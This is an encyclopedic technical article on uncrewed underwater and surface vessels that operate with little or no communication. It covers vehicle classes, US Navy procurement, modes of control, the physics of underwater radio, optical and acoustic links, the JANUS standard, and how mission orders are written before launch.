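# Uncrewed underwater and surface vessels operating with little or no communication

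## What it means for a vessel to work out of contact

An uncrewed underwater vehicle, which scientists usually call an autonomous underwater vehicle, is a submersible with no one aboard and no cable to an operator. An uncrewed surface vessel is a boat or ship with no one aboard, steered by a remote operator, its own software, or each in turn. Oceanographers, survey companies and navies use these craft to sample the water, map the seabed, hunt mines, patrol and attack. Sea water blocks radio, and sound travels through it slowly and carries little data, so an underwater vehicle spends most of a mission out of contact. Operators can usually reach a surface vessel by radio or satellite, but they lose contact if an opponent jams the link, a commander orders it switched off, or equipment fails.

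Uncrewed underwater vessels date back to the 1950s. *Autonomous Systems in the Underwater Domain* (Furgolle, 2026), a study for the French Institute of International Relations, starts its history with SPURV, a research vehicle that the University of Washington built with US Navy money. Operators controlled it with sound waves. It could dive to 3,000 metres and run for four hours, and the university used it to gather ocean data until 1979.

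Furgolle judges that underwater "autonomy" is still mostly remote operation or supervision. This judgment depends on a demanding definition, under which a vehicle must work far from base for long periods and adapt to events using only its own analysis of its own data. Many vehicles meet the easier standard of finishing a job without contact. Most of the difficulty in planning these missions comes from the gap between the two standards, because a vehicle may follow stored orders well for a day and still respond badly to something the orders did not cover.

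### Classes of vehicle

Underwater gliders stay out longest. A glider has no propeller. It makes itself slightly heavier than the water and sinks, and its wings turn part of the descent into forward motion. Then it makes itself lighter and glides back up. This uses very little energy but is very slow. In 2009 a Rutgers University glider crossed the Atlantic, covering more than 7,300 miles in 221 days, or about 33 miles a day. Rutgers and the manufacturer Teledyne Marine launched its successor, Redwing, in October 2025 to attempt the first trip round the world by an underwater robot. Redwing can stay at sea for a year or two at a time, according to Rutgers University's *In a World First, Autonomous Robot Glider to Circle the Globe*.

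Torpedo-shaped survey vehicles have a battery-powered propeller, and their endurance is measured in hours. The REMUS family is the standard example. The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution (WHOI) designed the smallest model in common use, which its *REMUS 100* lists as 19 centimetres across, 37 kilograms in weight and able to work down to 100 metres. The manufacturer HII's data sheet, *REMUS 300* (2022), lists three batteries, with estimated endurance of 10, 20 or 30 hours and maximum ranges of 55, 110 or 165 kilometres, which means a speed of about 3 knots in each case. A larger vehicle does not necessarily run for longer. The one in WHOI's *REMUS 6000* weighs 862 kilograms because it is built to reach 6,000 metres, and it runs for up to 22 hours, less than the REMUS 300 with its largest battery.

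Extra-large vehicles are closer to small submarines. Orca, which Boeing and HII build for the US Navy, is 85 feet (26 metres) long, weighs 85 tons and leaves from a pier without a mother ship, according to the trade outlet ExecutiveGov (2026). Its payload bay is 34 feet long. *SOF Week 2026* (Camargos Pereira, 2026) lists its intended work as long-range reconnaissance, mine laying, seabed warfare and carrying payloads, and traces its design to an earlier Boeing vehicle, Echo Voyager. Boeing intended Echo Voyager to stay out for six months, but it runs submerged for only several days before it must surface to recharge its batteries from a diesel generator. Even a vehicle of this kind therefore surfaces at intervals, which gives operators a chance to communicate with it.

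Among surface vessels, small attack and patrol boats are the best known, because of Ukraine's Magura. Ukrainian military intelligence developed it in versions V5 and V7, and Furgolle classes it as remotely operated, so its usefulness depends on a communications link. Saronic's Corsair, an American boat of the same general kind, is 24 feet long and can carry about 1,000 pounds over 1,000 nautical miles, with a top speed above 35 knots. How long such boats can stay out depends heavily on their speed. MarineLink's *MARTAC T38 USV Completes 8-Day Autonomous Mission Offshore* relays a company's account of a 38-foot boat that stayed out for eight days by averaging little more than 4 knots, though it could exceed 50 in short bursts.

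Ship-sized vessels make up the last class. Sea Hunter and its near-twin Seahawk are each about 41 metres long and displace 142.3 tonnes at full load, according to the U.S. Navy's *Medium Unmanned Surface Vessel (MUSV)* (2025). ON&T's *Sea Hunter and Seahawk Hit Milestones at RIMPAC* (2026) reports a company claim that in 2026 Sea Hunter travelled more than 2,000 nautical miles from Pearl Harbor to San Diego under the control of its own software.

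### The US programmes in late 2026

The US Navy has moved ship-sized vessels furthest out of the experimental stage. It transferred Seahawk from the acquisition community to the operational fleet on 14 April 2026 (Eshleman 2026, *Seahawk Unmanned Surface Vessel Transferred to Fleet During Signing Ceremony*). Seahawk then became the first medium uncrewed vessel to deploy operationally with an aircraft carrier strike group, that of the USS Theodore Roosevelt. The Navy sent it before deciding how such vessels should fit into the fleet. Bradley Martin, a retired captain now at the research organisation RAND, told Breaking Defense that the Navy would want to learn how reliably it can communicate with Seahawk and whether to station it close in or over the horizon (*A Navy carrier is about to deploy with a robot ship*).

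Gassler and Trinque (2026) told the Senate in April, in *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*, that the US Navy had cancelled its previous competition, the Modular Attack Surface Craft, because commercial designs were mature enough to buy after a demonstration at sea. On 29 September the Navy ordered 30 medium vessels, ten each from Galliano Marine Services, HII and Saronic, at an average of $40 million each. It expects the first before the fiscal year ends in September 2027. Military Times' *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M* (2026) also reports that the Navy dismissed Gassler on 5 August, after eight months leading the programme, and that two excluded firms, Blue Water Autonomy and Saildrone, have sued.

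At the start of the year, Marine Technology Magazine (2026) called Orca's future uncertain. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, had questioned whether Orca would ever become an established procurement programme, and press reports in late 2025 described a draft Navy plan to cancel it or redirect its money. But the Navy's shipbuilding plan, released in May, provides for two Orcas in fiscal 2027 and 16 through fiscal 2031, according to ExecutiveGov, which cites Defense News. As of August 2026, the Navy planned to buy Orcas, but Congress must approve the money each year, and the Pentagon is also pursuing an alternative. In March, its Defense Innovation Unit picked a rival vehicle, Anduril's Dive-XL, for a project that requires more than 1,000 nautical miles of travel without GPS.

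### Three kinds of control

Asking how often a person can change what a vessel does next helps show who is in charge of it from minute to minute. The vessel's class, or the word "autonomous" in a press release, isn't enough to tell.

Under continuous remote steering, a person can intervene at any moment. For five days in June 2026, the company ACUA Ocean operated its surface vessel PIONEER from a control room in Plymouth, England, while the vessel was 16 to 20 nautical miles offshore. MarineLink's *ACUA Ocean USV Collects 100 Hours of Continuous Multi-Domain Data* (2026) describes staff monitoring and controlling the vessel throughout, while a second team near Cheltenham operated its radio-surveillance equipment. Magura is also steered remotely in this way.

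Under supervision with occasional orders, software steers the vessel and people give it instructions at intervals. For example, Marine Technology News reported that Redwing's pilots planned to adjust its course each time it surfaced during a 73,000-kilometre route. They could not direct it between surfacings.

When a vessel works alone, people make their last decision at the start of the mission. A REMUS 6000 surveys its area independently, and people study the data afterwards. Surface vessels can now do something similar. The Vanguard USA's *Navy to buy 30 medium uncrewed surface vessels for $1.2B* cites a Navy official who said that boats had to run for roughly 26 hours and more than 360 nautical miles on a single input from a control station to qualify for the Navy's September order. A boat that needs no further instructions may still have an open link and someone watching it, however,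 and sending it out without that link is harder.

Company accounts often blur these distinctions. In MarineLink's *Saronic Completes Multi-Day Corsair Deployment with 24/7 Operations* (2026), Saronic says eight Corsairs carried out "autonomous missions controlled remotely" from a centre on shore during a week-long test. This probably means that people supervised the boats, choosing the tasks while software did the driving. The company says the boats also kept going with communications disabled.

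One vessel can pass through all three kinds of control in a day. The X300, a small underwater vehicle in *Sea Trial Validation of the ROS-DESERT Middleware with Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (2026), has a Wi-Fi antenna that works only at the surface. An operator could drive it clear of the ship over Wi-Fi in the morning. Once it dives, a surface vessel acting as a gateway (a relay between sound underwater and radio above) could send it an occasional order. If it then swims beyond the gateway's range, it is out of contact until evening. Whoever approves such a mission has to approve each stage and each handover, when two people may each believe that the other has control, or that nobody does.

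### Planned silence and loss of contact

Operators expect an underwater vessel to be silent while it is submerged. Redwing reported by satellite every eight to twelve hours, and between reports its pilots could not tell whether it was still working. If it had flooded a minute after diving, their first sign of trouble would have been a missing report, up to twelve hours later. Because operators can detect a loss of contact only when a scheduled report is missed, the schedule determines how long a failure can go unnoticed.

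"Loss of contact" here means the failure of an expected contact, so planned silence does not count. Even a missed contact may not matter much. If Redwing surfaced and could not connect, its instructions were to carry on, which is sensible for a slow vehicle in an empty ocean with another chance to connect a few hours later.

Losing contact with a vessel does not mean it has failed, because operators on shore cannot tell a wreck from a healthy vessel that cannot get a message through. A vessel can also be disabled while its link still works, as happened to the glider Redwing at the end of its voyage. On 16 January 2026 its pilot received an abort alert. The glider had surfaced unexpectedly and could not dive again, probably because a large animal had struck it and damaged the buoyancy system. *Redwing recovery* (2026), from RUCOOL, the Rutgers ocean-observing centre, recounts how the glider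 drifted for four months while the team followed it with satellite data and drift forecasts, until a passing sailing vessel picked it up on 19 May.

Surface operations usually assume that the link will be there, and people build the work around it. If PIONEER's connection had dropped on the third day, the team in Plymouth could not have steered the vessel, and the Cheltenham team would have lost the use of its equipment in the middle of the job. Losing the link is also more serious at higher speeds. A Corsair at 35 knots covers more than a kilometre in a minute, while a REMUS 300 at its usual pace covers about 90 metres. A boat with no one steering also remains in traffic, which a submerged vehicle mostly avoids.

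Whether a vessel has lost contact depends more on what was planned than on whether it is underwater or on the surface. If a commander orders a patrol boat to switch off its radio for six hours, the boat has lost contact only if it fails to report in the seventh. An underwater vehicle working beside a gateway may be expected to stay in contact, over a link that can fail at any minute. The US Navy's plans depend on the link to its uncrewed ships. Gassler and Trinque told the Senate that crewed ships would assure command of uncrewed ones "under the most challenging combat conditions", when an enemy will also be trying hardest to jam the link.

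### What the vessel has aboard

A vessel out of contact depends entirely on the equipment and software aboard. Typically, sensors such as sonar, cameras, a compass and a depth gauge collect information about the vehicle and its surroundings, and software uses some of it to estimate the vehicle's position. GPS does not work under water, so the estimate there relies largely on dead reckoning (working out position from speed, heading and time), and its error grows until an outside fix corrects it. A planner turns the mission's goals into a route. *A Survey on Sensor-based Planning and Control for Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (2026) describes planners that compute a collision-free path from existing seabed maps and make more immediate adjustments as the sensors detect obstacles. Vehicle control converts the route into speeds and then into commands to the motor and fins. A safety monitor checks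 such things as depth and battery charge and can end the mission if one goes out of bounds. Designers try to keep this simple software separate from the more complex planner, so that a planner error cannot disable it. The X300 splits the work between a "front seat", which handles navigation, depth control and checks on the vehicle's condition, and a "back seat", which plans the mission and sends the front seat its targets. Its monitor is therefore grouped with basic control rather than kept on its own, a common compromise in small vessels.

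This equipment cannot make up for missing instructions, so a planner has to settle several matters before launch. The first is how much communication the vehicle can have, since that limits everything else. Next come the orders, including the commander's intent: what the mission must achieve, why, and within what limits. The planner then chooses when and where the vehicle will make contact, and whether it will surface, wait, return, continue or disable itself if an expected contact fails. Several vehicles working together need a way to divide the job when they can barely communicate. A surface craft needs its satellite and radio links chosen in advance, along with a response to losing them. It must also keep clear of other ships under the 1972 collision regulations (COLREGs) with no one on the bridge. If the vessel carries a weapon, someone has to decide what it may attack without further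 approval. Whoever signs off on the mission also has to decide which tests are enough to clear the vessel for launch.

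## How much communication a submerged vehicle can have

A submerged vehicle can exchange messages by radio, light or sound. Radio usually fails within metres and light within about a hundred metres, so almost all longer-range messages travel as sound. Acoustic modems, which send data through water as sound, can reach tens of kilometres, but their data rates are thousands of times lower than those of an ordinary internet connection.

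### Radio

Sea water conducts electricity. A radio wave entering it drives electric currents, which turn the wave's energy into heat. Engineers describe the loss with the skin depth δ, the distance over which the wave's field falls to about 37% of its strength (1/e):

δ = √(2 / ωμσ) = 1 / √(πfμσ)

Here f is the frequency in hertz, ω is 2πf, μ is the magnetic permeability of water (4π × 10⁻⁷ henries per metre, almost the same as in a vacuum) and σ is the conductivity, about 4 siemens per metre in sea water. The formula gives 1.8 metres at 20 kHz and 29 metres at 76 Hz.

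The signal loses 8.7 decibels (dB) over each skin depth. Decibels are logarithmic, so a loss of 10 dB leaves a tenth of the power and a loss of 20 dB leaves a hundredth. If a receiver can still pick up the signal after it has lost 50 dB on the way down, the receiver works to a depth of about 10 metres at 20 kHz and about 170 metres at 76 Hz.

Ordinary radio frequencies are nearly useless under water by comparison. A 2.4 GHz Wi-Fi signal disappears within about 10 centimetres in sea water, according to Hydro International's *Underwater Communications and the Level of Autonomy of AUVs*, so the X300's Wi-Fi antenna works only at the surface.

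Navies broadcast to submarines at very low frequencies, between 3 and 30 kHz, from enormous antennas on shore. A 20 kHz wave is 15 kilometres long in air, and an antenna much smaller than the wave transmits very poorly. Receiving is easier because most of the background noise at these frequencies comes from distant lightning, and the sea weakens it along with the signal, so a poor antenna can still pick out the message at shallow depth. A submarine can therefore receive with a trailing wire but can't answer. Such low frequencies offer little bandwidth (the span of frequencies a signal can occupy), so the broadcast carries a few hundred bits per second at best. The US Navy's 76 Hz transmitters, which it closed in 2004, reached much deeper but took minutes to send a few letters.

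An uncrewed vehicle could use these broadcasts if it had the receiver, a long enough wire and access to a navy's transmitter, but a small survey vehicle normally has none of these.

### Light

Blue-green light, with wavelengths of roughly 450 to 550 nanometres, passes through water better than any other colour. Its range depends on how clear the water is and is at most about 100 metres, according to *Underwater acoustic communications* by Li, Chitre and Stojanovic. In trials, optical modems have sent several megabits per second over tens of metres. At 5 megabits per second, a vehicle could send a one-megabyte sonar image in 1.6 seconds.

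An optical link requires the transmitter and receiver to be aligned before they can exchange data. A narrow beam needs careful pointing, and widening it spreads the power and shortens the range. Sediment and plankton scatter the light, so a link that works offshore may fail in a harbour. Near the surface, daylight can swamp the detector. Optical links are therefore most useful for offloading a vehicle's stored data at a docking station or beside a sensor on the seabed.

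Another short-range method sends data between two coils through a changing magnetic field. *A Systematic Review on Shallow-Water Internet of Things*, by Mohamed, Far and colleagues, lists it with radio, light and sound as a technology for underwater modems. Murky water does not affect it, but the field weakens with roughly the cube of the distance, which limits its range.

### How sound weakens

Sound travels through sea water at about 1,500 metres per second and loses power in two ways. It spreads over a larger area as it goes, and the water absorbs some of it as heat. Adding the two gives the transmission loss in decibels:

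TL = 10k log₁₀(r) + αR

In this formula r is the distance in metres and R the same distance in kilometres. The factor k is 2 when sound spreads in all directions, as it does near the source in deep water, and 1 when the surface and seabed trap it in a layer. Engineers often use 1.5 as a compromise. The absorption α depends on frequency, and Thorp's formula, from 1967, gives a standard approximation in decibels per kilometre, with f now in kilohertz:

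α = 0.11f² / (1 + f²) + 44f² / (4,100 + f²) + 0.000275f² + 0.003

The first two terms come mainly from boric acid and magnesium sulphate dissolved in the sea, and the f² term comes from the water's viscosity. The formula gives an absorption of 0.07 dB per kilometre at 1 kHz, 1.2 at 10 kHz and 34 at 100 kHz. It fits cold, deep water, and actual absorption varies with temperature, salinity and depth.

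Over 10 kilometres, with a spreading factor k of 1.5, spreading weakens an acoustic signal by 60 dB at every frequency. Absorption adds less than 1 dB of loss at 1 kHz and 12 dB at 10 kHz. At 100 kHz it adds 340 dB, a factor of 10³⁴, which no transmitter could overcome.

The signal also has to stand out from noise. Distant ships, breaking waves and turbulence make sound everywhere in the ocean. According to Li and colleagues, this background noise falls by about 17 dB for each tenfold rise in frequency from 1 kHz to several tens of kilohertz. Cracking ice adds noise near the poles, as do snapping shrimp in warm shallow water. The shrimp make sharp clicks, which interfere with receivers designed for steady noise. *Underwater Acoustic Communications and Networking* (Chitre, Shahabudeen and Stojanovic, 2008) describes detection and decoding methods that handle these clicks better.

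A single nearby noise source can matter more than any of this. In *Comparative Analysis of Throughput Maximization Strategies in Underwater Acoustic Networks*, Cosimo, Montanari and colleagues tested modems in the Gulf of La Spezia and found constant interference at 50 kHz, close to their own 40 kHz signal. They suspected a yacht's echo sounder. One of their signal types did worse at 100 metres than farther away, and its widest-band version delivered no packets. On nearby days in the same area, the same signal type worked well at up to 600 metres. A planner who tested the link only during the interference would have misjudged the site.

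### Echoes, movement and shadow zones

Echoes can make even a strong signal unreadable. Suppose a vehicle and a receiver are 1 kilometre apart, each 50 metres below the surface. Sound reflected from the surface travels 5 metres farther than the direct sound and arrives 3.3 milliseconds later. At 10,000 symbols (the separate signal states that carry the data) per second, each symbol's echo overlaps the symbol sent 33 places later. More bounces between surface and seabed add more echoes. Li and colleagues describe delays of tens of milliseconds, in a channel that may stay stable for only about a tenth of a second, so the receiver has to keep re-estimating the pattern of echoes as it decodes.

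Echoes are worst on long, shallow, horizontal paths. Sound travelling straight up through deep water produces few echoes, and researchers have sent video over such paths. A ship directly above a deep survey vehicle should therefore have a better link than one the same distance away to the side. Even so, a message to a vehicle at 6,000 metres and the reply take a total of eight seconds to travel through the water.

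Movement stretches or compresses the signal, an effect called Doppler shift. The proportional change is the speed of approach divided by the speed of sound. At 3 knots (about 1.5 metres per second), it is 0.1 per cent, which shifts a 10 kHz tone by 10 Hz. A radio signal would change about 200,000 times less at the same speed. Receivers can correct for this within limits. The modem maker Subnero specifies a tolerance of "±4 knots or better" for its S40H series. Two vehicles heading straight towards each other at 3 knots each close at 6 knots, which exceeds the 4 knots Subnero specifies.

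Sound also bends towards water where it travels more slowly, and its speed depends on temperature, salinity and pressure. This bending leaves shadow zones that little of the sound reaches. Clouds of bubbles near the surface can also block sound. A vehicle may lose the link at 2 kilometres and regain it at 4, or lose it by diving 20 metres.

Changing depth can improve a submerged vehicle's acoustic link. Song, Stojanovic and Chitre, in *Underwater Acoustic Communications*, a report on a 2018 workshop, describe a vehicle under Arctic ice that used predictions of how sound would travel to choose depths away from dead spots. They also warn that in some places even a low data rate over a short range is hard to achieve. A planner can give the vehicle a second depth to try before it treats a silent modem as failed.

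### Why distance costs data rate

A higher-frequency signal loses more power to absorption but meets less background noise. Moving a signal from 5 to 20 kHz, for instance, lowers the noise by about 10 dB. The extra absorption is just under 4 dB over 1 kilometre, so the change improves the link, but over 10 kilometres it reaches 37 dB and makes the link unusable.

An underwater acoustic link has a best frequency and a usable band around it. As the link gets longer, the best frequency falls and the band narrows. Milica Stojanovic worked out the effect on capacity in 2006. Lucani, Stojanovic and Médard then related the power and bandwidth a link needs to its distance and capacity in *On the Relationship between Transmission Power and Capacity of an Underwater Acoustic Communication Channel* (2008). A later review by Li and colleagues gives a usable bandwidth of about 1 kHz for a single 100-kilometre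 link and about 10 kHz for a 10-kilometre link. A chain of ten relays 10 kilometres apart could thus use ten times the bandwidth of one long link, but someone would have to deploy the relays.

Shannon's formula turns bandwidth into a ceiling on data rate:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the capacity in bits per second, B the bandwidth in hertz, and S/N the ratio of signal power to noise power. If the signal is ten times as strong as the noise, a bandwidth of 10 kHz allows at most 35 kilobits per second (kbps), and 1 kHz allows at most 3.5 kbps. Real links are slower because of echoes and fading.

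Kilfoyle and Baggeroer (2000), in *The state of the art in underwater acoustic telemetry*, reviewed progress since 1982. Engineers commonly credit them with the rule of thumb that range in kilometres multiplied by data rate in kbps rarely exceeds about 40. The rule is useful for checking manufacturers' claims, but it describes what systems had achieved at the time rather than a physical limit, and a clean vertical link can exceed it.

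Commercial modems fall within this limit on data rate multiplied by range. LinkQuest's *UWM10000 Specifications* give 2 kbps of useful data at 7 kilometres, or at 10 kilometres with a directional transmitter, for a product of 14 to 20 kbps·km. LinkQuest's *UWM2000 Specifications* give 6.6 kbps over 1.2 to 1.5 kilometres for a smaller model, a product of 8 to 10. Subnero's S40H comes closest to the limit, with up to 33 kbps at up to 1 kilometre, although both maximums depend on conditions and may not occur together.

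Published summaries can give much higher figures. *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024) includes a table that lists about 10 kbps for all distances from 5 to 100 kilometres. At 100 kilometres, the product of range and data rate would be 1,000 km·kbps. Sending 10 kbps in the 1 kHz of bandwidth available at that distance would require a signal at least a thousand times as strong as the noise, even with perfect equipment. The figure is plausible near 5 kilometres, but planners should not rely on it at much longer distances. Hydro International's estimate of a few hundred bits per second at tens of kilometres is a much safer basis for planning a mission.

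Recent experiments still show a trade-off between range and data rate. Li and Zheng, in *Experimental Evaluation of JANUS Fast Modes in Very High Acoustic Frequency Bands*, sent data at up to 34.5 kilobits per second using frequencies around 115 kHz, where Thorp's formula gives a loss of 37 dB per kilometre. They also cite a field experiment that used 300 to 400 Hz to send 200 bits per second over 33 kilometres.

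Communication also depends on the receiving equipment. Researchers are still working on links of a few kilometres, and the *Underwater Acoustic Channel Library* (2026) includes recordings made at 3 and 7 kilometres so that engineers can test modems against real sea conditions. One pair of receivers had 16 hydrophones (underwater microphones) spaced 3.75 metres apart in a vertical line 56 metres long. Combining many hydrophones helps a receiver separate the signal from its echoes. A ship or a mooring can hang such a line in the water, but a REMUS 100 is far too small to carry one, so a link may work well from vehicle to ship but badly from ship to vehicle.

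### JANUS, the common standard

Most modem makers use their own signals, so one company's modem usually cannot communicate with another's. NATO's research centre in La Spezia developed JANUS to solve this problem, and Cosimo and colleagues call it the only established standard for underwater communication. Its uses include first contact between different makes of modem, which can then negotiate a switch to a faster signal, and messages to or from a submarine in distress.

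JANUS gives up speed for reliability. The standard divides its original band, 9.44 to 13.6 kHz, into 13 pairs of tones. To send one coded bit, or chip, the modem plays one tone of a pair for about 6.3 milliseconds, then hops to another pair. By the time it returns to the first pair, most echoes of the earlier tone have died away. The receiver only has to detect which of two tones is louder. This is much easier than tracking the exact shape of a wave through changing water.

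The basic packet holds 64 bits. An error-correcting code turns them into 144 chips, about two for each bit, so that the receiver can repair some mistakes. Two chips take 12.5 milliseconds, which gives the standard's basic rate of 80 bits per second. The transmitter first sends a fixed 32-chip opening so that the receiver can find the start of the message. With this opening, the packet lasts 1.1 seconds, so a vehicle that sends only single packets averages 58 bits per second. NATO has since defined five bands up to 31.25 kHz, and the fastest carries 125 bits per second.

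Cosimo and colleagues compared JANUS with binary phase-shift keying (BPSK), a faster method that puts data in the timing of the wave. They sent at least 50 packets in each test, in harbour water less than 6 metres deep at La Spezia and in similarly shallow water at Chioggia, near Venice. JANUS delivered a larger share of its packets, often all of them at La Spezia. BPSK still delivered more data per second at Chioggia out to 600 metres, because its higher rate outweighed the packets it lost. They ran JANUS around 40 kHz, outside its official bands, so the ranges don't apply directly to a standard modem. It probably still makes sense to send an abort order by the more reliable method and a batch of temperature readings by the faster one.

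Li and Zheng combined the two methods in experiments by sending a JANUS packet first and then the faster data. In most tests, the faster data had about one wrong bit in a thousand after error correction. If those errors were independent, about four in ten of the 512-bit packets would contain at least one, so a vehicle would often have to resend.

### How long messages take

A 200-byte status report, enough for position, depth, battery charge and a few fault codes, takes 20 seconds to send at 80 bits per second. A one-megabyte sonar image takes about 28 hours at the same rate, longer than most survey vehicles can run.

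The time sound takes to travel through water adds to the delay. Over 10 kilometres, sound takes 6.7 seconds each way, so a question and its answer spend more than 13 seconds in transit, in addition to the time needed to send them. A vehicle moving at 3 knots covers 20 metres in that time. An operator could still order it to return home, but the delay would be too long to steer it around a rock.

The travel time of sound also slows the transfer of large files, because most modems cannot transmit and receive at once. Suppose a vehicle sends blocks of 1,000 bytes over 10 kilometres at 2 kbps and waits for an acknowledgement after each one. Every block takes 4 seconds to send and another 13 to confirm, so the effective rate drops to about 460 bits per second, less than a quarter of the modem's rated speed. Sending many blocks before asking which ones arrived recovers most of the loss, but sharing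 the channel with other vehicles lowers the rate again.

A vehicle can work within this limit by sending conclusions instead of images. According to Hydro International, an acoustic link can carry status, position, environmental sensor readings and sonar detections, but not live sonar images beyond about 100 metres. If software aboard finds a mine-like object and reports its position, type and confidence in 25 bytes, the message is 40,000 times smaller than the image. The operator then has to trust the software's judgement or wait for the vehicle to return. As a compromise, the vehicle can send a small picture of the object, cropped and compressed to about 10 kilobytes, which takes 40 seconds at 2 kbps.

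### Energy and the risk of detection

LinkQuest's longer-range modem uses 40 watts to transmit, 0.9 to receive and 0.009 to sleep. Sending a one-megabyte image at 2 kbps would take 67 minutes and 44 watt-hours. Sending 24 status reports of 200 bytes each would use only about 0.2 watt-hours in total, while keeping the receiver on all day would use 22. On a long mission, the choice that most affects energy use is therefore often whether to listen continuously. But a vehicle whose modem sleeps between set times cannot receive an urgent order until the modem next wakes.

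The energy needed to send data also depends on the choice of signal. In the Italian trials, JANUS used 3 to 30 times as much energy as BPSK for each bit sent. The difference was smaller when Cosimo and colleagues counted only the bits that arrived, and at Chioggia one version of JANUS used about as much energy per received bit as BPSK.

For a military vehicle, the greater drawback of transmitting may be that it reveals the sender. Anyone with hydrophones in the area may hear a modem and learn that something is there, and in which direction, without decoding the message. They may also have better equipment than the intended receiver. An ideal array of 24 hydrophones improves reception by about 14 dB. At 10 kHz, with k at 1.5 and the same noise in both places, a signal that a single hydrophone can barely receive at 2 kilometres would be equally clear to the array at nearly 7 kilometres. JANUS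 signals are easier to detect because NATO publishes their frequencies and fixed opening so that every modem can recognise them.

A transmitter can make a message harder to pick out of the noise by spreading it over a wide band, so that little of its power falls at any one frequency. Chitre and colleagues list this among the benefits of spread-spectrum signals, but they also report a Mediterranean trial at up to 6 kilometres in which such a signal performed much worse than a conventional multi-carrier one. Another method is to record a short test sound from the receiver, reverse it in time and play it back from an array, so that the sound concentrates at the receiver's position. Making the test sound can give away the receiver, which has to repeat it as the water changes. Movement makes the method harder to use, so it suits a fixed station better than a travelling vehicle.

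A commander may therefore forbid a vehicle to transmit even when the link works. The vehicle can still receive, but the sender gets no acknowledgement and has to repeat important orders. If each attempt had an independent 80% chance of arriving, three attempts would all fail less than 1% of the time. In practice the attempts are not independent, since a vehicle in a shadow zone may miss all three. Spacing the repeats over an hour, while the vehicle moves and changes depth, gives the order a better chance of arriving than sending them one after another.

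The sending times in the table below exclude travel time, acknowledgements and repeats, and apply only if the commander allows the vehicle to transmit.

| Message | Size | Channel | Sending time | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order to abort or return | 64 bits | JANUS, up to a few kilometres | 1.1 seconds | Yes, with repeats |
| Short order from shore | A few characters | Very low frequency radio, to about 10 metres' depth | Seconds | Only with a naval transmitter and a suitable antenna; no reply |
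| Status report | 200 bytes | JANUS, up to a few kilometres | 20 seconds | Yes |
| Status report | 200 bytes | Sound at 200 bits per second, about 30 kilometres | 8 seconds | Possible, but the low-frequency equipment is too bulky for small vehicles |
| Twenty sonar detections | 500 bytes | Sound at 2 kbps, 7 kilometres | 2 seconds | Yes |
| Cropped sonar picture | 10 kilobytes | Sound at 2 kbps, 7 kilometres | 40 seconds | Yes, if the link holds |
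| Full sonar image | 1 megabyte | JANUS | 28 hours | No |
| Full sonar image | 1 megabyte | Sound at 2 kbps, 7 kilometres | 67 minutes | Rarely worth the energy; surface or wait for recovery |
| Full sonar image | 1 megabyte | Sound at 33 kbps, within 1 kilometre | 4 minutes | In good conditions |
| Full sonar image | 1 megabyte | Light at 5 megabits per second, tens of metres | 1.6 seconds | Yes, in clear water with the two ends aligned |
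| Live remote steering | Continuous | Sound, 10 kilometres | Continuous | No; the reply takes at least 13 seconds |
| Anything by Wi-Fi | Any | 2.4 GHz radio, submerged | None | No; surface first |

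## Writing the orders before launch

Few messages can reach a submerged vehicle after launch, so its orders have to settle in advance most of what a commander would otherwise decide during the mission. Officers handle a similar problem with human subordinates by explaining the commander's intent. A subordinate who knows the mission's purpose can change the plan when it stops making sense. An essay published by CIMSEC, a forum on maritime security, describes an officer who told his superior he would enter from one side, then saw on the spot that he should use the other and did so. But according to the essay, such improvising makes some superiors nervous, with good reason.

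Conventional mission software cannot work out what a mission's purpose implies. If a company wants a seabed map to choose a cable route, a human surveyor will realise that one complete block is more useful than scattered parts of three. A vehicle will act on this only if someone has expressed it as something the software can calculate, such as a higher score for finishing one block before starting the next. Writing orders for a vehicle is mostly this kind of conversion, and the planner has to do it for every part of the intent that might matter once the vehicle is out of contact.

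### A ten-day survey and its orders

In this invented example, an unarmed vehicle has ten days to map three blocks of seabed, A, B and C, for a cable company. It travels through the water at 1.5 metres per second, about 3 knots, and its battery lasts 250 hours at that speed. The recovery point is 60 kilometres away, or 11 hours in still water. Block A takes 90 hours, B takes 70 and C takes 40. With the trips out and back, the mission should last 222 hours, and a ship will wait until hour 240.

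At hour 101, as it starts block B, the vehicle meets a current of 0.75 metres per second that no one forecast. The current runs parallel to the survey lines and will be against the vehicle on the way home. A 10-kilometre line that took 1.9 hours now takes 3.7 hours against the current and 1.2 hours with it, so each pair of lines takes a third longer. Block B will need 93 hours, block C 53 and the trip home 22. If the vehicle did everything on its list, it would get back at hour 270, 20 hours after its battery runs out. Then, partway through block B, the vehicle detects an unknown vessel stopped above unsurveyed lines.

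The orders for this mission could look like this:

| Element | In the survey orders | What the vehicle needs to measure or know |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Map 95% of the seabed in each block | Area covered so far |
| Area | The three blocks and a corridor to the recovery point | Its position and the likely error |
| Time limit | Reach the recovery point by hour 240 | Time, and speed over the seabed |
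| Priorities | Safe return first, then A, B and C in that order | Time and energy each block still needs |
| Forbidden areas and actions | Keep out of the charted anchorage; stay 1,000 metres from any vessel | Distance to the vessel |
| Changes it may make alone | Reorder lines, turn them to suit the current, skip some, drop block C | How each change affects the time and energy needed |
| Decisions it may not make | Leave the area, follow or inspect a vessel, stay out longer | Limits to check every new plan against |
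| End of the mission | All blocks mapped, or only enough battery left to get home with 10 hours to spare | Battery charge and the current on the way home |

The right-hand column often exposes problems. A single underwater microphone can detect a ship's engine but normally cannot measure its distance reliably, so a vehicle with no better sensor cannot obey a 1,000-metre limit. The planner must either fit a more capable sonar or replace the limit with a rule the vehicle can follow, such as staying deeper than 50 metres whenever it hears an engine.

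One ranking of priorities may not suit the whole mission. *Underwater Embodied Intelligence for Autonomous Robots* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) treats a mission as a balance between progress on the task, uncertainty and physical demands such as energy use, and argues that the balance shifts as the mission goes on. A vehicle in unknown terrain may need to reduce its uncertainty first, one on a long monitoring mission may need to save energy, and one near an underwater structure may have to put its safety margin ahead of coverage.

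### A fixed script of waypoints

The simplest way to encode the orders is as a list. The planner draws survey lines on a chart, and software converts them into waypoints, each with a depth and a speed. The vehicle steers for the first waypoint until it comes within a set distance, then heads for the next. *Nested Autonomy for Unmanned Marine Vehicles with MOOS-IvP* (Benjamin, Schmidt and colleagues, 2010) describes early underwater missions of this type. Operators could not steer the vehicles remotely, so they reduced the risk by making the missions as predictable as possible, and they looked at the data only after recovering the vehicles.

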